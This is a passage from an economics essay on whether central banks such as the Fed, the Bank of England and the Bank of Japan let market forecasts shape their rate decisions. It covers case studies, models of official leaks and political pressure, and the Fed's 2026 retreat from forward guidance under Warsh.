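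Cotton found the second pattern. After global rates rose by one point, economists raised their inflation forecasts by about 0.8 points and growth forecasts by about 0.6, and lowered their unemployment forecasts by about 0.4. Investors seem to underreact to economic news that shows up in interest rates abroad. Cotton found no such underreaction to the part of domestic rate movements not shared with other countries.

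These surprises show that central banks do not simply do what the market expects, but we cannot infer from them how much weight the banks give to expectations. If investors' forecast is 4 basis points too low because they have underreacted to news, a bank with α = 0 will surprise them by 4 basis points on average, and a bank with α = 0.5 by 2. A surprise of 2 basis points could therefore come from a bank that moved halfway toward a poor forecast or from one that ignored a better forecast.

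### What happened when banks and investors disagreed

We can learn more from individual meetings than from averages if we know what officials wanted before investors made up their minds. The next table compares investors' expectations about two to four weeks before seven decisions with their expectations just before the announcement. The first decision was about bond purchases and the others were about interest rates.

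| Decision | Expectation some weeks before | Expectation on the eve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, September 2013 | Smaller bond purchases | Smaller bond purchases | No reduction |
| Fed, March 2017 | Probably no change | Rise of 25 basis points | Rise of 25 |
| Bank of England, November 2021 | Rise of 15 basis points | Rise of 15 | No change |
| Fed, June 2022 | Rise of 50 basis points | Rise of 75 | Rise of 75 |
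| Bank of Japan, July 2024 | Probably no change | Investors disagreed | Rise to 0.25% |
| Bank of Japan, December 2024 | Probably a rise | No change | No change |
| Bank of Japan, January 2025 | Investors disagreed | Rise of 25 basis points | Rise of 25 |

In 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. In June it said it expected to reduce these purchases later in the year if the economy improved as it hoped. By September most investors expected the first reduction at that month's meeting.

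The Federal Reserve minutes show that members discussed this expectation. Those who favoured a reduction thought the economy had met the conditions the Fed had set out in June. They also worried that delaying a reduction that markets apparently considered the most likely outcome would make the Fed less credible and harder to predict.

Those who preferred to wait found the recent data disappointing and pointed out that financial conditions had tightened since the spring. Mortgage rates had risen, possibly because investors expected less support from the Fed. If so, the forecast of a reduction had weakened the case for one. Some of those present thought a reduction might push rates up further, because investors could take it as the first step toward a general tightening of policy.

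All but one of the voting members decided to wait, although several described it as a relatively close call. Quartz's *The Fed knew the markets would throw a fit* reported that investors were unprepared and that government bond yields fell sharply. The market's forecast seems to have affected this decision in two opposite ways, and the effect through borrowing costs may have been stronger. If the decision was as close as the minutes suggest, a committee with a high surprise weight would have reduced its purchases.

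**The Fed in March 2017.** Fed officials wanted to raise rates, but investors did not believe they would. In December 2016 officials had projected three rate rises for 2017. Large banks expected two, because the Fed had raised rates less often than it projected in each of the previous two years. According to the minutes of the meeting that ended on February 1, many policymakers thought a rise might be appropriate "fairly soon", but traders responded to the minutes by lowering the probability they gave to a March rise.

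About two weeks before the March meeting, that chance was 30%. Spicer and Saphir (2017), in *Confronted by market doubts, Federal Reserve drove March rate rise expectations*, reported for Reuters that William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, then startled investors in a television interview, and several colleagues followed with similar messages. By the time the chair, Janet Yellen, spoke on the Friday, the chance was 80%. The Federal Reserve minutes for March also report that investors had come to read the Fed's communications as implying high odds of a rise. The Fed then raised its range to 0.75–1%. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2017), Yellen presented the rise as part of a gradual plan that the Committee had held for some time.

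In this case, the Fed intended to raise the rate before investors expected it to. It probably wanted to avoid surprising them, since it went to so much trouble to prepare them. But we cannot tell whether it would have gone ahead if investors had still put the chance of an increase at 30% on the eve of the meeting. If it would have waited, investors' doubts could have delayed the increase, but officials persuaded them in time. Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted to leave the rate unchanged despite the new expectations (Federal Reserve, 2017).

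Spicer and Saphir also quoted research by the bank Wells Fargo, which found that markets had put the chance of a rise at 60% or more a month before 24 of the 27 quarter-point rises since 1991. We would see this whether the Fed raised rates only when investors were ready or always made sure to warn them. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know about the meetings at which most of the committee favoured a rise, investors did not expect one, and the Fed waited.

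In autumn 2021, the Bank of England's policy rate was 0.1%, and inflation was rising quickly as the economy reopened after the pandemic. In mid-October the governor, Andrew Bailey, said the Bank would have to act if inflation threatened to stay high. Investors took this as a promise and almost fully priced in a rise to 0.25% at the November meeting.

The Bank's committee voted seven to two to leave the rate unchanged. The majority wanted to see how many people would lose their jobs now that the government had stopped paying furloughed workers' wages. The Bank also published a forecast, based on the market's expected path for rates, in which inflation ended up slightly below the 2% target. This implied that investors expected rates to rise too far. Short-term government bond yields fell sharply after the announcement.

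The Bank had said that rates would probably need to rise within months, so raising them in November would have done little harm and avoided the surprise. Its decision to wait is fairly strong evidence that its surprise weight was low, at least at that meeting. Within six weeks it surprised forecasters in the other direction, raising the rate to 0.25% in December although many economists expected it to wait because of the new Omicron variant of the virus.

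In September 2013 and November 2021, the central bank did less than investors expected. Ehrmann and Hubert's results suggest that this may disrupt markets less than doing more than expected. When a central bank moved further than economists expected, an unexpected tightening of 100 basis points raised short-term interest rates by about 100 basis points. When the same surprise came from a bank that did less than expected, for example by making a smaller cut, short-term rates rose by less than 10. Ehrmann and Hubert think investors take an unexpectedly large move as a sign that the bank sees stronger inflation or weaker growth than they do, while an unexpectedly small move has many possible explanations. A bank that worries about market movements would then have more reason to prepare investors for a change than for a delay. The surprise-weight model treats the two kinds of surprise alike.

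In May 2022 the Fed raised its rate by 50 basis points. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that rises of the same size were likely at the next two meetings and that the Fed's rate-setting committee was not actively considering a rise of 75. Investors therefore expected a rise of 50 in June.

Five days before the June decision, the government reported that consumer prices had risen by 8.6% in a year, more than economists had forecast. A survey published the same day suggested that the public expected higher inflation in the long run. The Fed's blackout period had begun, so officials could not comment in public. But the following Monday, newspapers reported that a rise of 75 basis points was likely to be under discussion, and by the eve of the decision investors thought it almost certain. The Committee raised the rate by 75, with only Esther George, the president of the Kansas City Fed, voting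 for 50.

Economic data probably drove the Fed's decision to raise rates by 75 basis points in June 2022, since the inflation report gave both officials and investors a reason to change their minds. The forecast may still have mattered, as some members might have hesitated to raise by 75 if investors had continued to expect 50. Their discussion is still private because the Fed releases transcripts of its meetings after about five years. In a record that uses forecasts from the day before each meeting, June 2022 appears as a correct forecast, although investors had expected 50 a week earlier.

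On July 31, 2024, the Bank of Japan raised its policy rate from a range of 0–0.1% to about 0.25%. Most economists polled earlier that month had expected no change, and investors became more confident of a rise only when Japanese media reported, just before the decision, that the board was considering one. The yen rose, and investors who had borrowed in yen to buy assets abroad began to sell them. Weak American employment figures then further alarmed investors. On August 5, the Nikkei share index fell by 12.4%, its largest one-day percentage fall since 1987.

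Two days later a deputy governor, Shinichi Uchida, said that the Bank would not raise rates while markets were unstable. He was unusually explicit that market movements could delay a decision. This was not a promise to follow forecasts, because a calm market might still expect the wrong decision.

The next two decisions that investors thought might bring a rise caused much less disturbance. At the end of November, investors thought a December rise more likely than not, but they changed their minds after news reports that officials saw little harm in waiting. The Bank left its rate unchanged in December. In January 2025, the governor and a deputy governor said publicly that the board would discuss a rise at its next meeting. Investors became almost certain of a rise, and the Bank raised its rate to 0.5%.

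The Bank of Japan gave clearer signals before the January rise than before the July one, and it may have learned from August to avoid surprises. But in December it also wanted to know more about Japanese wages and the policies of the incoming American government, so it had reasons to wait that did not depend on market expectations. As in March 2017, the signals reached investors before the decision, so the final match is weak evidence of what the Bank would have done if investors had ignored them.

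### How could we measure the forecast's effect?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of market expectations on the decisions they predict. Most research on policy surprises is about how markets react to central banks. To study the opposite effect, researchers would need changes in the market's forecast that were unrelated to the economy.

In the surprise-weight model, an unrelated error of δ in the forecast moves the decision by αδ, so we could estimate α if we could observe such errors. If α were 0.25, an upward error of 8 basis points would raise the decision by 2 basis points on average. Since the bank moves in steps of 25, that would mean about 8 more rises in every 100 meetings with such an error.

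Such a small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose the errors are typically 3 basis points and other unexplained factors move the decision by about 8. An estimate of 0.25 would reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, only after about 455 meetings, or 57 years at the Fed's eight meetings a year. A sample as large as Cotton's, which covers about 1,800 announcements by nine central banks, would be big enough, but only if those banks had similar surprise weights and we could find usable errors in all nine markets.

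Finding suitable errors is harder, but political statements might be one source. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, collected tweets in which President Trump criticised the Fed and called for lower rates. They measured the change in fed funds futures over a short period around each tweet, so other news was unlikely to explain it. The tweets lowered the expected policy rate by a cumulative average of about 10 basis points, and by up to 18.5 for the most distant months.

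Changes in the forecast after a tweet don't isolate the forecast's effect on the Fed, even though a tweet contains no data on inflation or employment, because Fed officials can read tweets too. If the Fed later cut its rate, it might have been giving in to the president rather than following the market. It might also have resisted a cut it would otherwise have made, to show its independence. Investors presumably lowered their forecasts because they thought the pressure might work, so the forecast would have been right even if no official ever looked at a futures price.

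Large trades that a fund has to make for its own reasons would be a better test, provided that they reveal nothing about the economy, the price stays distorted until the meeting, and the distortion does not change borrowing costs enough to affect the decision by itself. The price will often not stay distorted, because other traders profit from correcting it. If everyone knew why the price had moved, investors would not rearrange their portfolios to match it, and a bank that wanted to avoid hurting them would have no reason to follow it. A null result would then not show whether banks follow prices that investors believe.

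Researchers could improve any of these designs by accounting for the Fed staff's forecasts, which the Fed also publishes after about five years. These show how the economy looked to the Committee before it voted. If two meetings had similar staff forecasts but different market expectations, the difference in expectations would be less likely to reflect something officials knew about the economy.

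Researchers could also test whether banks respond less to late news, as the surprise-weight model predicts. This test does not depend on errors in prices. Statistical agencies fix their publication dates far in advance, so whether an inflation report appears three weeks or one day before a rate decision is largely a matter of chance. Researchers could therefore compare a bank's decisions after early and late reports that surprised economists by the same amount. But officials might also respond less to a late report because they have had less time to study it. And if investors can rearrange their portfolios within hours, even a bank that cares about them a great deal could respond fully to a report from the previous day, so finding no difference would not prove that α is zero.

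Transcripts could provide more direct evidence than Stein and Sunderam's count of remarks about markets. A researcher could look for members who say they prefer one decision but vote for another because investors expect it. Even a few such votes at close meetings would be informative. This method would miss members who adjusted their views to the market's forecast before the meeting, and those who did what investors expected but gave an economic reason instead.

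## Who can move the market's forecast, and does the decision follow?

Officials, politicians and large investors sometimes have reasons to push the market's forecast up or down. If decisions tend to follow forecasts, someone could influence policy by moving the forecast, without persuading anyone on the committee. These attempts are also useful evidence, because we can check whether the decision moved in the same direction as the forecast.

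### Officials who lobby through the market

Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *Central Banking with Many Voices*, argues that Fed officials who disagree about rates compete to shape what investors expect. She assumes that officials dislike setting a rate that differs from what the Fed has led investors to expect, because that makes the Fed seem to have changed its mind. She also assumes that an official can mislead investors by leaking only the confidential facts that help one side, such as an unusually high internal growth forecast.

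Take a committee of two, in which a dove prefers a rate of 3.75% and a hawk prefers 4.25%. If neither talks to the press, they split the difference at 4.00%. If either does, each official's loss becomes

(1 − α)(r − own preferred rate)² + α(r − m)²

where m is what investors believe the officials' average preference to be. The committee chooses r to minimise the sum of the two losses. The officials' own preferences pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the result is

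r = (1 − α) × true average + αm

This has the same form as the surprise-weight rule. If α is 0.25 and the dove convinces investors that the average preference is 3.75%, the committee sets 0.75 × 4.00 + 0.25 × 3.75 = 3.94%, so the dove lowers the rate by 6 basis points without changing the hawk's mind.

The hawk's best reply is to leak facts that point the other way. Each then leaks more to offset the other, until both have released everything that helps them. In the model their distortions cancel, and investors correctly believe that the average is 4.00%. But the officials' views may change before the meeting, and the committee will now set a rate only three-quarters of the way from 4.00% to its new average. The next table shows each official's expected loss if their views change independently, with a standard deviation of 10 basis points.

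| Who leaks | Dove's loss | Hawk's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 506 | 506 |
| Only the dove | 398 | 867 |
| Only the hawk | 867 | 398 |
| Both | 516 | 516 |

The dove does better by leaking whether or not the hawk leaks, and the same is true of the hawk. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both leak and end up worse off than if neither had. The loss of flexibility is small in this example, but Vissing-Jorgensen thinks the damage to the Fed's reputation and to frank discussion could matter as much.

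The temptation to leak depends on how much the officials disagree and how much news is still to come. If their preferred rates were 50 basis points apart, the dove would leak even if the hawk kept quiet, as long as the standard deviation of that news was below about 35 basis points. The temptation grows as the meeting approaches because less news can still arrive. If officials could reveal only the true average, neither would gain by leaking, because the vote would reflect that average anyway.

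In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, expectations constrain the committee only if officials helped to create them. If she is right, neither a futures price distorted by a fund nor an outsider's forecast should affect the vote. In Stein and Sunderam's model, by contrast, the central bank worries about upsetting the bond market regardless of where investors' expectations came from.

### Leaks at the Fed

Vissing-Jorgensen searched the Fed's published records for the word "leak" and the names of three newspapers. She found 114 documents from 1948 to 2013 that discuss leaks, and 64 of them concern recent or possible leaks. In October 1989 Greenspan told colleagues that press reports had "very severely restricted our options, or it could". In June 2012 Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked the Committee to preserve its options and not to argue that "markets expect us to do X or Y".

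Fisher's remark suggests that members had used this argument, or that he expected them to. But the documents mostly show that officials worried about leaks, and some of the older ones concern Treasury financing or negotiations with Britain rather than interest rates. No one she quotes identifies a vote that a leak changed.

She also points out that the Fed made 62 of its 93 rate changes between scheduled meetings from 1982 to 1993, but only 7 of 62 from 1994 to 2016, after it began announcing its changes. She thinks the Fed became reluctant to act between meetings because a public announcement would limit its choices at the next one. It may also have found that investors preferred a regular schedule.

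In the best-known leak, Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sells policy newsletters, gave its clients confidential information in October 2012, a day before the Fed published the minutes of its September meeting (Fortune, 2017). Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in April 2017 over his part in the leak. According to Fox Business' *Richmond Fed's Lacker Announces Departure Effective Tuesday*, Lacker said that Medley's analyst already knew the details and that he may have seemed to confirm them by not refusing to comment.

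Vissing-Jorgensen thinks the case fits her theory, because Lacker was a hawk and the newsletter discussed at length a proposal to tie future policy to numerical conditions. The newsletter predicted that the Committee would soon agree on such conditions, and the Committee adopted them that December. The newsletter may have helped bring this about, or it may just have reported accurately where the discussion was heading. The case proves that confidential information reached paying clients. But if Lacker's account is right, someone else had leaked the details first, and that person's motive is unknown.

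Share prices provide less direct evidence. In *Information Transmission from the Federal Reserve to the Stock Market* (2020), Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen obtained the calendars of six Fed governors, with 28,771 entries from 2007 to 2018. Earlier research had found that American shares do better in even-numbered weeks, counting from each Fed meeting. They found that in those weeks, returns were 15 basis points higher on days when a governor spoke with a Reserve Bank president than on other days. The gains came after the first such contact of the day, so governors were probably not just calling colleagues because the market had risen.

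They tested 47 categories of contact at the 10% significance level, so we would expect four or five to pass by chance. But the main ones that passed all involved policymakers meeting one another, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The public did not know when most of these conversations took place, so the pattern is reasonable evidence that news leaves the Fed informally. It does not show who passed the news on, or that doing so changed a decision. The returns would have been the same whether officials were accurately revealing that policy would be easier than investors expected or trying to win votes.

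### Leaks, speeches and political pressure

The European Central Bank (ECB) offers a better test of whether decisions follow the market's forecast. *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks* (Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, 2023) examines 368 leaks about euro-area monetary policy from 2002 to 2021. In the 35 minutes around a leak, market interest rates moved 60–95% more than usual, and 15–30% more than around public statements by members of the ECB's Governing Council, which sets its rates. But leaks before a meeting, unlike public statements, usually did not bring market rates closer to the eventual decision.

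Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that most leaks come from officials in the minority and have little effect on policy. There is good evidence that the Council does not move most of the way toward a leaked forecast, but the evidence does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose the market's forecast is correct until a misleading leak moves it by 4 basis points. If the surprise weight is 0.25, the decision moves by 1 basis point. The decision is then 1 basis point from the original forecast and 3 from the new one, so the leak has made the forecast less accurate even though it influenced the decision. A misleading leak would make the forecast more accurate only if the weight were above 0.5.

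Their results also support the idea of a contest for investors' attention. In a longer account, *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks*, Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023) report that leaks are more common when policymakers disagree, and that public statements by ECB policymakers tend to reverse the leaks' effect on markets. Leaks peaked in 2019, at more than four per meeting, and became less frequent in 2020 and 2021, after Christine Lagarde became president of the ECB. Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *Informal Central Bank Communication*, describes how Lagarde restricted phones at meetings, sent out proposals up to a week ahead and spent more time building agreement. These changes may explain the decline, but the evidence is weak because the pandemic dominated both years.

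An official can also disagree in public, but this seems to be a weak way to move markets. The Chicago Fed's *Communicating Monetary Policy by Committee* (2025) reports a study of 481 speeches by FOMC members since 2007. The researchers measured how similar the wording of each speech was to the chair's latest press conference. When a speech with similar wording led investors to expect higher rates, short-term yields rose, while share prices and expected inflation fell, as they do after ordinary policy tightening. When a speech with different wording led investors to expect higher rates, yields rose less, and share prices and expected inflation rose.

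A hawk who contradicts the chair may therefore push up the expected policy rate, but investors do not treat the speech as a tightening the Committee has already endorsed. That would give dissenters a reason to leak confidential facts instead, since these also reveal something about colleagues' views. The study covers market reactions, not votes, so it does not show whether speeches of either kind changed decisions. *Oh What a Tangled Web We Weave* (Faust, 2016) offers a reason for investors' difficulty. Faust, a former Fed adviser, argues that most Fed communication reveals how much members disagree without explaining how they will reach a common decision.

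Politicians can also move the forecast. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 to identify when American officeholders publicly pressured the Fed. Each call for easier policy lowered near-term rate expectations by about 1 basis point, equivalent to a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of a quarter-point cut. Calls for tighter policy had no detectable effect.

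Unlike the ECB leaks, these calls each brought the forecast 0.5 to 0.8 basis points closer to the eventual decision. Baretti and colleagues think pressure may work partly through the market, with politicians changing investors' expectations and the Fed responding to those expectations. But politicians may call for cuts when the economy is weakening and the Fed is about to cut anyway. That would not easily explain why investors reacted more when the Board of Governors was politically aligned with the administration. They may have thought an aligned Board was more likely to give in. In that case the decision would follow the politicians, and the market's forecast would only anticipate it.

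### Banks that gain from low rates

Large financial institutions can also influence a central bank that dislikes surprises by making a rate rise more damaging. The basic surprise-weight model assumes that each investor is too small to affect the decision. Bonomi and Uppal also consider a market with N equally large institutions, all of which profit from lower rates. The bank sets (1 − α)ω + αx, where x is now the institutions' average position, so an institution that shifts its position by 1 basis point moves the policy rate by α/N basis points.

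Each institution therefore has a reason to invest as if rates would be lower than it really expects. It loses money on those investments, but the bank, not wanting to hurt it, sets a slightly lower rate, and the institution gains on the rest of its business. The policy rate ends up too low by

α²β / ((1 − α)(N − α))

where β measures how much the institutions want low rates. Suppose β is 90, which means that a policy rate 1 basis point lower is worth as much to an institution as reducing a 90-point mismatch in its investments by 1 point. With four institutions and α at 0.25, they take positions suited to a rate 8 basis points below the one the economy is expected to need, and the bank sets a rate 2 basis points too low. With forty institutions, the policy rate is only about 0.2 too low.

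Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The institutions forecast the policy rate correctly and accept a 6-point mismatch to keep the rate down. The central bank knows what they are doing, but once they have taken their positions, a surprise would still hurt them.

Like Stein and Sunderam, Bonomi and Uppal suggest appointing a central banker who cares less about market stability than society does. If this person's surprise weight is 0.1, the distortion in the example falls from 2 basis points to about 0.26. Each institution has less influence, so it distorts its position less, and the central bank also gives that position less weight. The best surprise weight is above zero because surprises still do damage.

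Such an appointment would also make the central bank's statements more credible. A central bank that expects institutions to take positions suited to low rates is tempted to exaggerate how high rates will go, and investors who know this discount what it says. In the model, it can then credibly give only a rough range for its intentions. If the central bank and large institutions interact repeatedly, it could also discipline them by threatening to stop giving useful guidance, but repeated interaction might also help the institutions collude.

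Some evidence supports parts of this account, but it doesn't show that the banks have moved the policy rate. Bonomi and Uppal cite research which found that the four largest American banks usually held derivatives that increased their exposure to interest rates instead of hedging it. Banks may take this risk simply because they expect to profit from it. Bonomi and Uppal also note that the governors' calendars record 1,573 contacts with financial institutions and their lobby groups, against 507 with other businesses and theirs. But the Fed has to meet banks because it regulates them.

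### What would it cost to move a forecast?

Someone could trade to try to change the forecast that officials see, and prediction markets look like the cheapest place to start. The Polymarket contract on the December 2026 decision had a turnover of just over $60 million by late November. A fed funds futures contract gains or loses $41.67 for each basis point, and the new rate will apply to 22 of December's 31 days. A quarter-point rise therefore changes the value of one December futures contract by $739, as much as it does for 739 one-dollar shares on a prediction market. By this measure, Polymarket's turnover equaled roughly 85,000 futures contracts, while traders often exchange several hundred thousand fed funds futures in a day, counting all months.

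To estimate what it would cost to move the price, we have to assume how large an order is needed, because turnover doesn't show this. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 95% and a manipulator sells until the price implies 75%. The average sale is at 85 cents, 10 cents below what the share is worth. If this takes 5 million shares, the expected loss is $500,000. If the same move in the futures market takes 100,000 contracts, the expected loss is about $7.4 million.

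In a closer decision, such a push might lower the actual chance of a rise by 5 points. A firm that would lose $100 million from a rise would then gain $5 million on average, which would cover the cost of the push on the prediction market but not in futures. Manipulating either market is also illegal in the United States.

The prediction market is worth manipulating only if officials pay attention to it. Fed staff study these markets, since a Fed economist co-wrote the comparison with Kalshi. There is less evidence that members consult the odds before voting, and the manager's September account of rate expectations did not include the odds.

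The New York Fed's survey is harder to move with money than the market's forecast, because nobody can buy its answers. If 63 firms reply, as in July 2026, one firm that changes its probability from 0% to 100% moves the average by 1.6 percentage points. At least seven firms would have to give answers they did not believe to move it by 10 points.

Arbitrage makes it hard to distort one market alone. If futures still imply a 95% chance of a rise when the prediction-market price has fallen to 75 cents, a trader can buy 739 shares and one December futures contract. If the Fed raises its rate by a quarter point, the trader makes $185 on the shares and loses $37 on the futures. If it leaves the rate unchanged, the trader loses $554 on the shares and makes $702 on the futures. Either way, the trader makes about $148 before fees and the cost of tying up money. Traders will keep buying the shares until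 the gap no longer covers those costs, so a manipulator would have to keep selling to them or distort the futures market too.

This protection is weaker when traders cannot tell whether there has been news. A large sale may come from someone who knows how the Committee is leaning, and if it does, it makes sense to follow the seller rather than bet against them. A leak can therefore move the forecast for much less money than trading can. After the newspaper reports of June 2022, for example, other traders believed what they had read, so they had no reason to push the price back.

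## Does a central bank that gives less guidance stop following market forecasts?

If officials' words can move the market's forecast, a central bank might get a more independent forecast by saying less. The Fed has been trying this since June 2026, when Kevin Warsh first chaired the FOMC. But a committee that gives less guidance doesn't necessarily defer less to markets, because it can still vote for whatever investors expect. Detailed guidance doesn't oblige a committee to follow futures prices either.

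### Warsh's case against guidance

In his August 28 speech *In Our Time*, given at a symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Warsh (2026) called forward guidance essential during the global financial crisis but argued that the Fed had kept it for too long. He thinks officials who announce what they expect to do make "quasi-commitments" that prevent them from choosing freely later.

Guidance also affects what investors pay attention to. If they mainly study the Fed, the Fed learns little new from market prices, as Morris and Shin argued. Warsh wants the Fed to learn from share prices, Treasury prices and trading volumes, the dollar, the cost of credit and commodity prices. When investors rely on the Fed's guidance and the Fed relies on market prices, he said, both are more likely to miss new developments. He expects people without financial assets to suffer most from the resulting mistakes, through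 higher inflation or lost jobs.

Warsh also declined to say how the Fed would respond to strong or weak data. He thinks economists do not understand the economy well enough to write down a reliable reaction function, and that the factors that matter most change over time.

Warsh called the danger a "hall-of-mirrors problem" and cited Bernanke, as well as Stein and Sunderam. But both sources worried mainly about the Fed deferring to the market. Bernanke used the phrase to describe a Fed that tries to meet the market's expectations, and he wanted the Fed to explain itself more clearly. Stein and Sunderam proposed appointing officials who care less about the bond market, and those officials wouldn't have to say less.

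### What the Fed changed

At Warsh's first meeting, the Committee cut its statement by more than half. The statement went from 341 words to 132 according to Fortune (2026), and from 244 to 114 according to GSFM's *Word Count Of Federal Open Market Committee Press Release Statements*. The figures apparently differ because the two sources count different parts of the text.

The new statement contained no forward guidance. Warsh encouraged his colleagues to submit interest-rate projections for the dot plot but did not submit one himself, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He gave the Committee one policy proposal to discuss instead of the usual range of alternatives. He also announced a task force on communications and expected a review to cover the dots, press conferences and minutes.

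In July, Warsh raised the idea of holding six scheduled meetings a year, which would let more information accumulate between them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026). In October, he announced that some meetings would cover strategy, with no policy decision, as Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reported. With six decisions a year instead of eight, the average gap between them grows from six and a half weeks to almost nine. Investors will have more news to interpret before each vote, and if the Committee decides against raising rates, it will usually have to wait longer for another chance.

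Removing the guidance was also a signal, because the old wording had pointed toward lower rates. The April statement referred to "additional adjustments". Hammack (2026), in *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack*, explained that the phrase was meant to indicate a pause in rate cuts rather than an end to them. She agreed with holding the rate in April but dissented because she thought this hint of further cuts was no longer appropriate.

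When the Committee dropped the hint in June, investors could infer that cuts had become less likely. Nine officials also projected a rise by the end of the year. Market prices implied a first rise in early 2027 before the meeting and in October after it, according to Cooper (2026), in *Fed Review-Jun 2026*. The highest policy rate that investors expected rose 19 basis points that day, to 4.13%. A reporter told Warsh that markets were treating the officials' projections, known as the dots, as guidance. He replied that his colleagues had made them in pencil and did not feel bound by them.

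Warsh's own speech in Jackson Hole contained a good deal of guidance, although he joked that nobody should call it that. He said that prices should be the Fed's main focus and that he would be hard pressed to describe financial conditions as restrictive. He also said that officials had work to do unless they were confident that underlying inflation was moving to target "clearly and at sufficient speed". In September he cited this standard to explain the rate rise, according to the Federal Reserve transcript. The October statement, which Morningstar reproduced, also included a forward-looking sentence about how more information would help the Committee choose its policy.

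### Evidence that guidance slows people down

Warsh cited *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) to show that guidance can mislead investors. Engstrom, a Fed economist, studied private interest-rate forecasts made since the Fed began publishing the dots in January 2012. At many horizons, the dots had smaller errors than consensus surveys, statistical models and several market-based forecasts, so forecasters had good reason to use them. But the Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, and forecasters seemed to keep relying on them after newer information had made them outdated. The gap between a current forecast and the last dots therefore helped predict the forecast's error.

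Suppose the dots show a policy rate of 3.8% at the end of the year, and later data justify a forecast of 4.2%. A forecaster who still gives the dots a weight of one quarter will predict 4.1%, which is 10 basis points too low. If the central bank has a surprise weight of 0.25, this error will lower the rate it sets by 2.5 basis points. Old guidance could then influence the decision through the market even if no official still believed it.

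Engstrom's results support only part of Warsh's case. Without the dots, forecasters would lose a source of accurate information. More frequent updates might reduce the delay without removing that information. The delay was also weaker in market prices, which Warsh wants the Fed to learn from, than in surveys. Engstrom published the paper shortly before Warsh took office. By July, Engstrom was a special adviser to the chairman, according to the Federal Reserve minutes.

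Warsh's evidence that guidance can constrain the Fed comes from *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* (Romer and Romer, 2026). In September 2020 the FOMC said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum level and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to go moderately higher. In 2021 inflation surged before officials thought employment had recovered. The FOMC did not raise its rate until March 2022, and annual inflation exceeded 7% that summer.

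Romer and Romer conclude that the guidance contributed to the delay. Officials had kept the right to change it if new risks appeared, but they seem to have felt some obligation to follow it. They had also chosen the wording without considering that inflation might rise far above target before employment recovered. In July 2022 Powell, then the chair, said of this commitment, "I don't think I would do that again."

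Officials' beliefs probably mattered more than their guidance. Many of them worried that inflation would fall too low again, saw large social benefits in a very strong labour market, and expected high inflation to be temporary. With those beliefs, they might have waited to raise rates even if they had promised nothing. Romer and Romer still think the delay was unreasonable, because even the overoptimistic forecasts of the time showed inflation above target and unemployment unusually low a year ahead.

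Deference to markets may also have contributed. In July 2021 several officials suggested reducing the Fed's bond purchases gradually, so that the announcement would not tighten financial conditions too much. Because officials also saw benefits in ending the purchases before raising the policy rate, Romer and Romer suggest that fear of unsettling markets, as the Fed had done in 2013, may have indirectly delayed the first rise. Dropping guidance would not have removed that fear.

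Romer and Romer think guidance is sometimes desirable, particularly when the policy rate is near zero, but that Fed officials should use it sparingly and word it to allow for a wide range of outcomes. Warsh has similarly said that guidance should have a limited role in normal times.

### The case for saying more

The most obvious objection is that markets will become more volatile. When a reporter raised this in June, Warsh answered that markets work best when they react to data and less well when investors ask how the Fed will react to the data.

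Most finance experts seem unconvinced that less guidance would help markets. The Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* reports a poll on whether substantially less guidance and communication would measurably improve the functioning of financial markets over Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by respondents' confidence, 12% agreed, 31% were uncertain and 56% disagreed. Stefan Nagel, who was uncertain, thought less guidance might increase volatility but that some recent guidance had confused people. Douglas Diamond, also uncertain, said guidance had not worked well in the 2020s. The question was about markets, so someone who disagreed could still think the Fed would make better decisions if it said less.

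Higher volatility would not prove Warsh wrong either. Prices should move more if they reflect investors' own information instead of the Fed's statements, but also if investors are just guessing what the Fed will do. We would need to know why volatility had increased.

Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, objected more fundamentally in her response to the poll that the Fed has to explain its reaction function if it wants to learn what investors think about the economy. Suppose investors raise their forecast of the policy rate by 0.3 percentage points because they expect higher inflation. If they think the Fed raises the rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, their inflation forecast has risen by 0.2 points. If they think the Fed raises it by only 0.5 points, their inflation forecast has risen by 0.6 points. Officials can't tell which has happened unless they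 know which reaction function investors have in mind.

This is a strong objection to Warsh's refusal to describe a reaction function. He can look at prices that depend less directly on the policy rate, such as commodity prices, but investors consider future policy when they trade commodities too. Even a rough account of how the Fed would respond to higher inflation would help, and the Fed could give one without announcing a rate or promising to follow a formula.

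Investors may also take the Fed's silence as a sign that their forecast is right. In March 2017 officials spoke up because they thought investors were underestimating the chance of a rate rise. Investors who remember such corrections may assume that the Fed would object to a badly mistaken forecast. This would not happen if officials never commented on the outlook for rates, but Warsh gave strong hints in August, so investors might reasonably take his silence before another meeting as approval. They would then take larger positions based on their forecast, and a surprise would do more damage.

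### How silence could increase deference

In the surprise-weight model, a central bank that says less can follow the market more, because it acts fully only on what investors already know. If officials decide the rate should rise further than investors expect but don't say so, the bank will hold back part of the rise to limit the surprise.

Because the bank said nothing, investors kept a mistaken forecast, and the bank partly followed it, even though it cares no more about investors than before. To defer less while also saying less, the bank would have to lower its surprise weight, which nothing in Warsh's reforms does directly.

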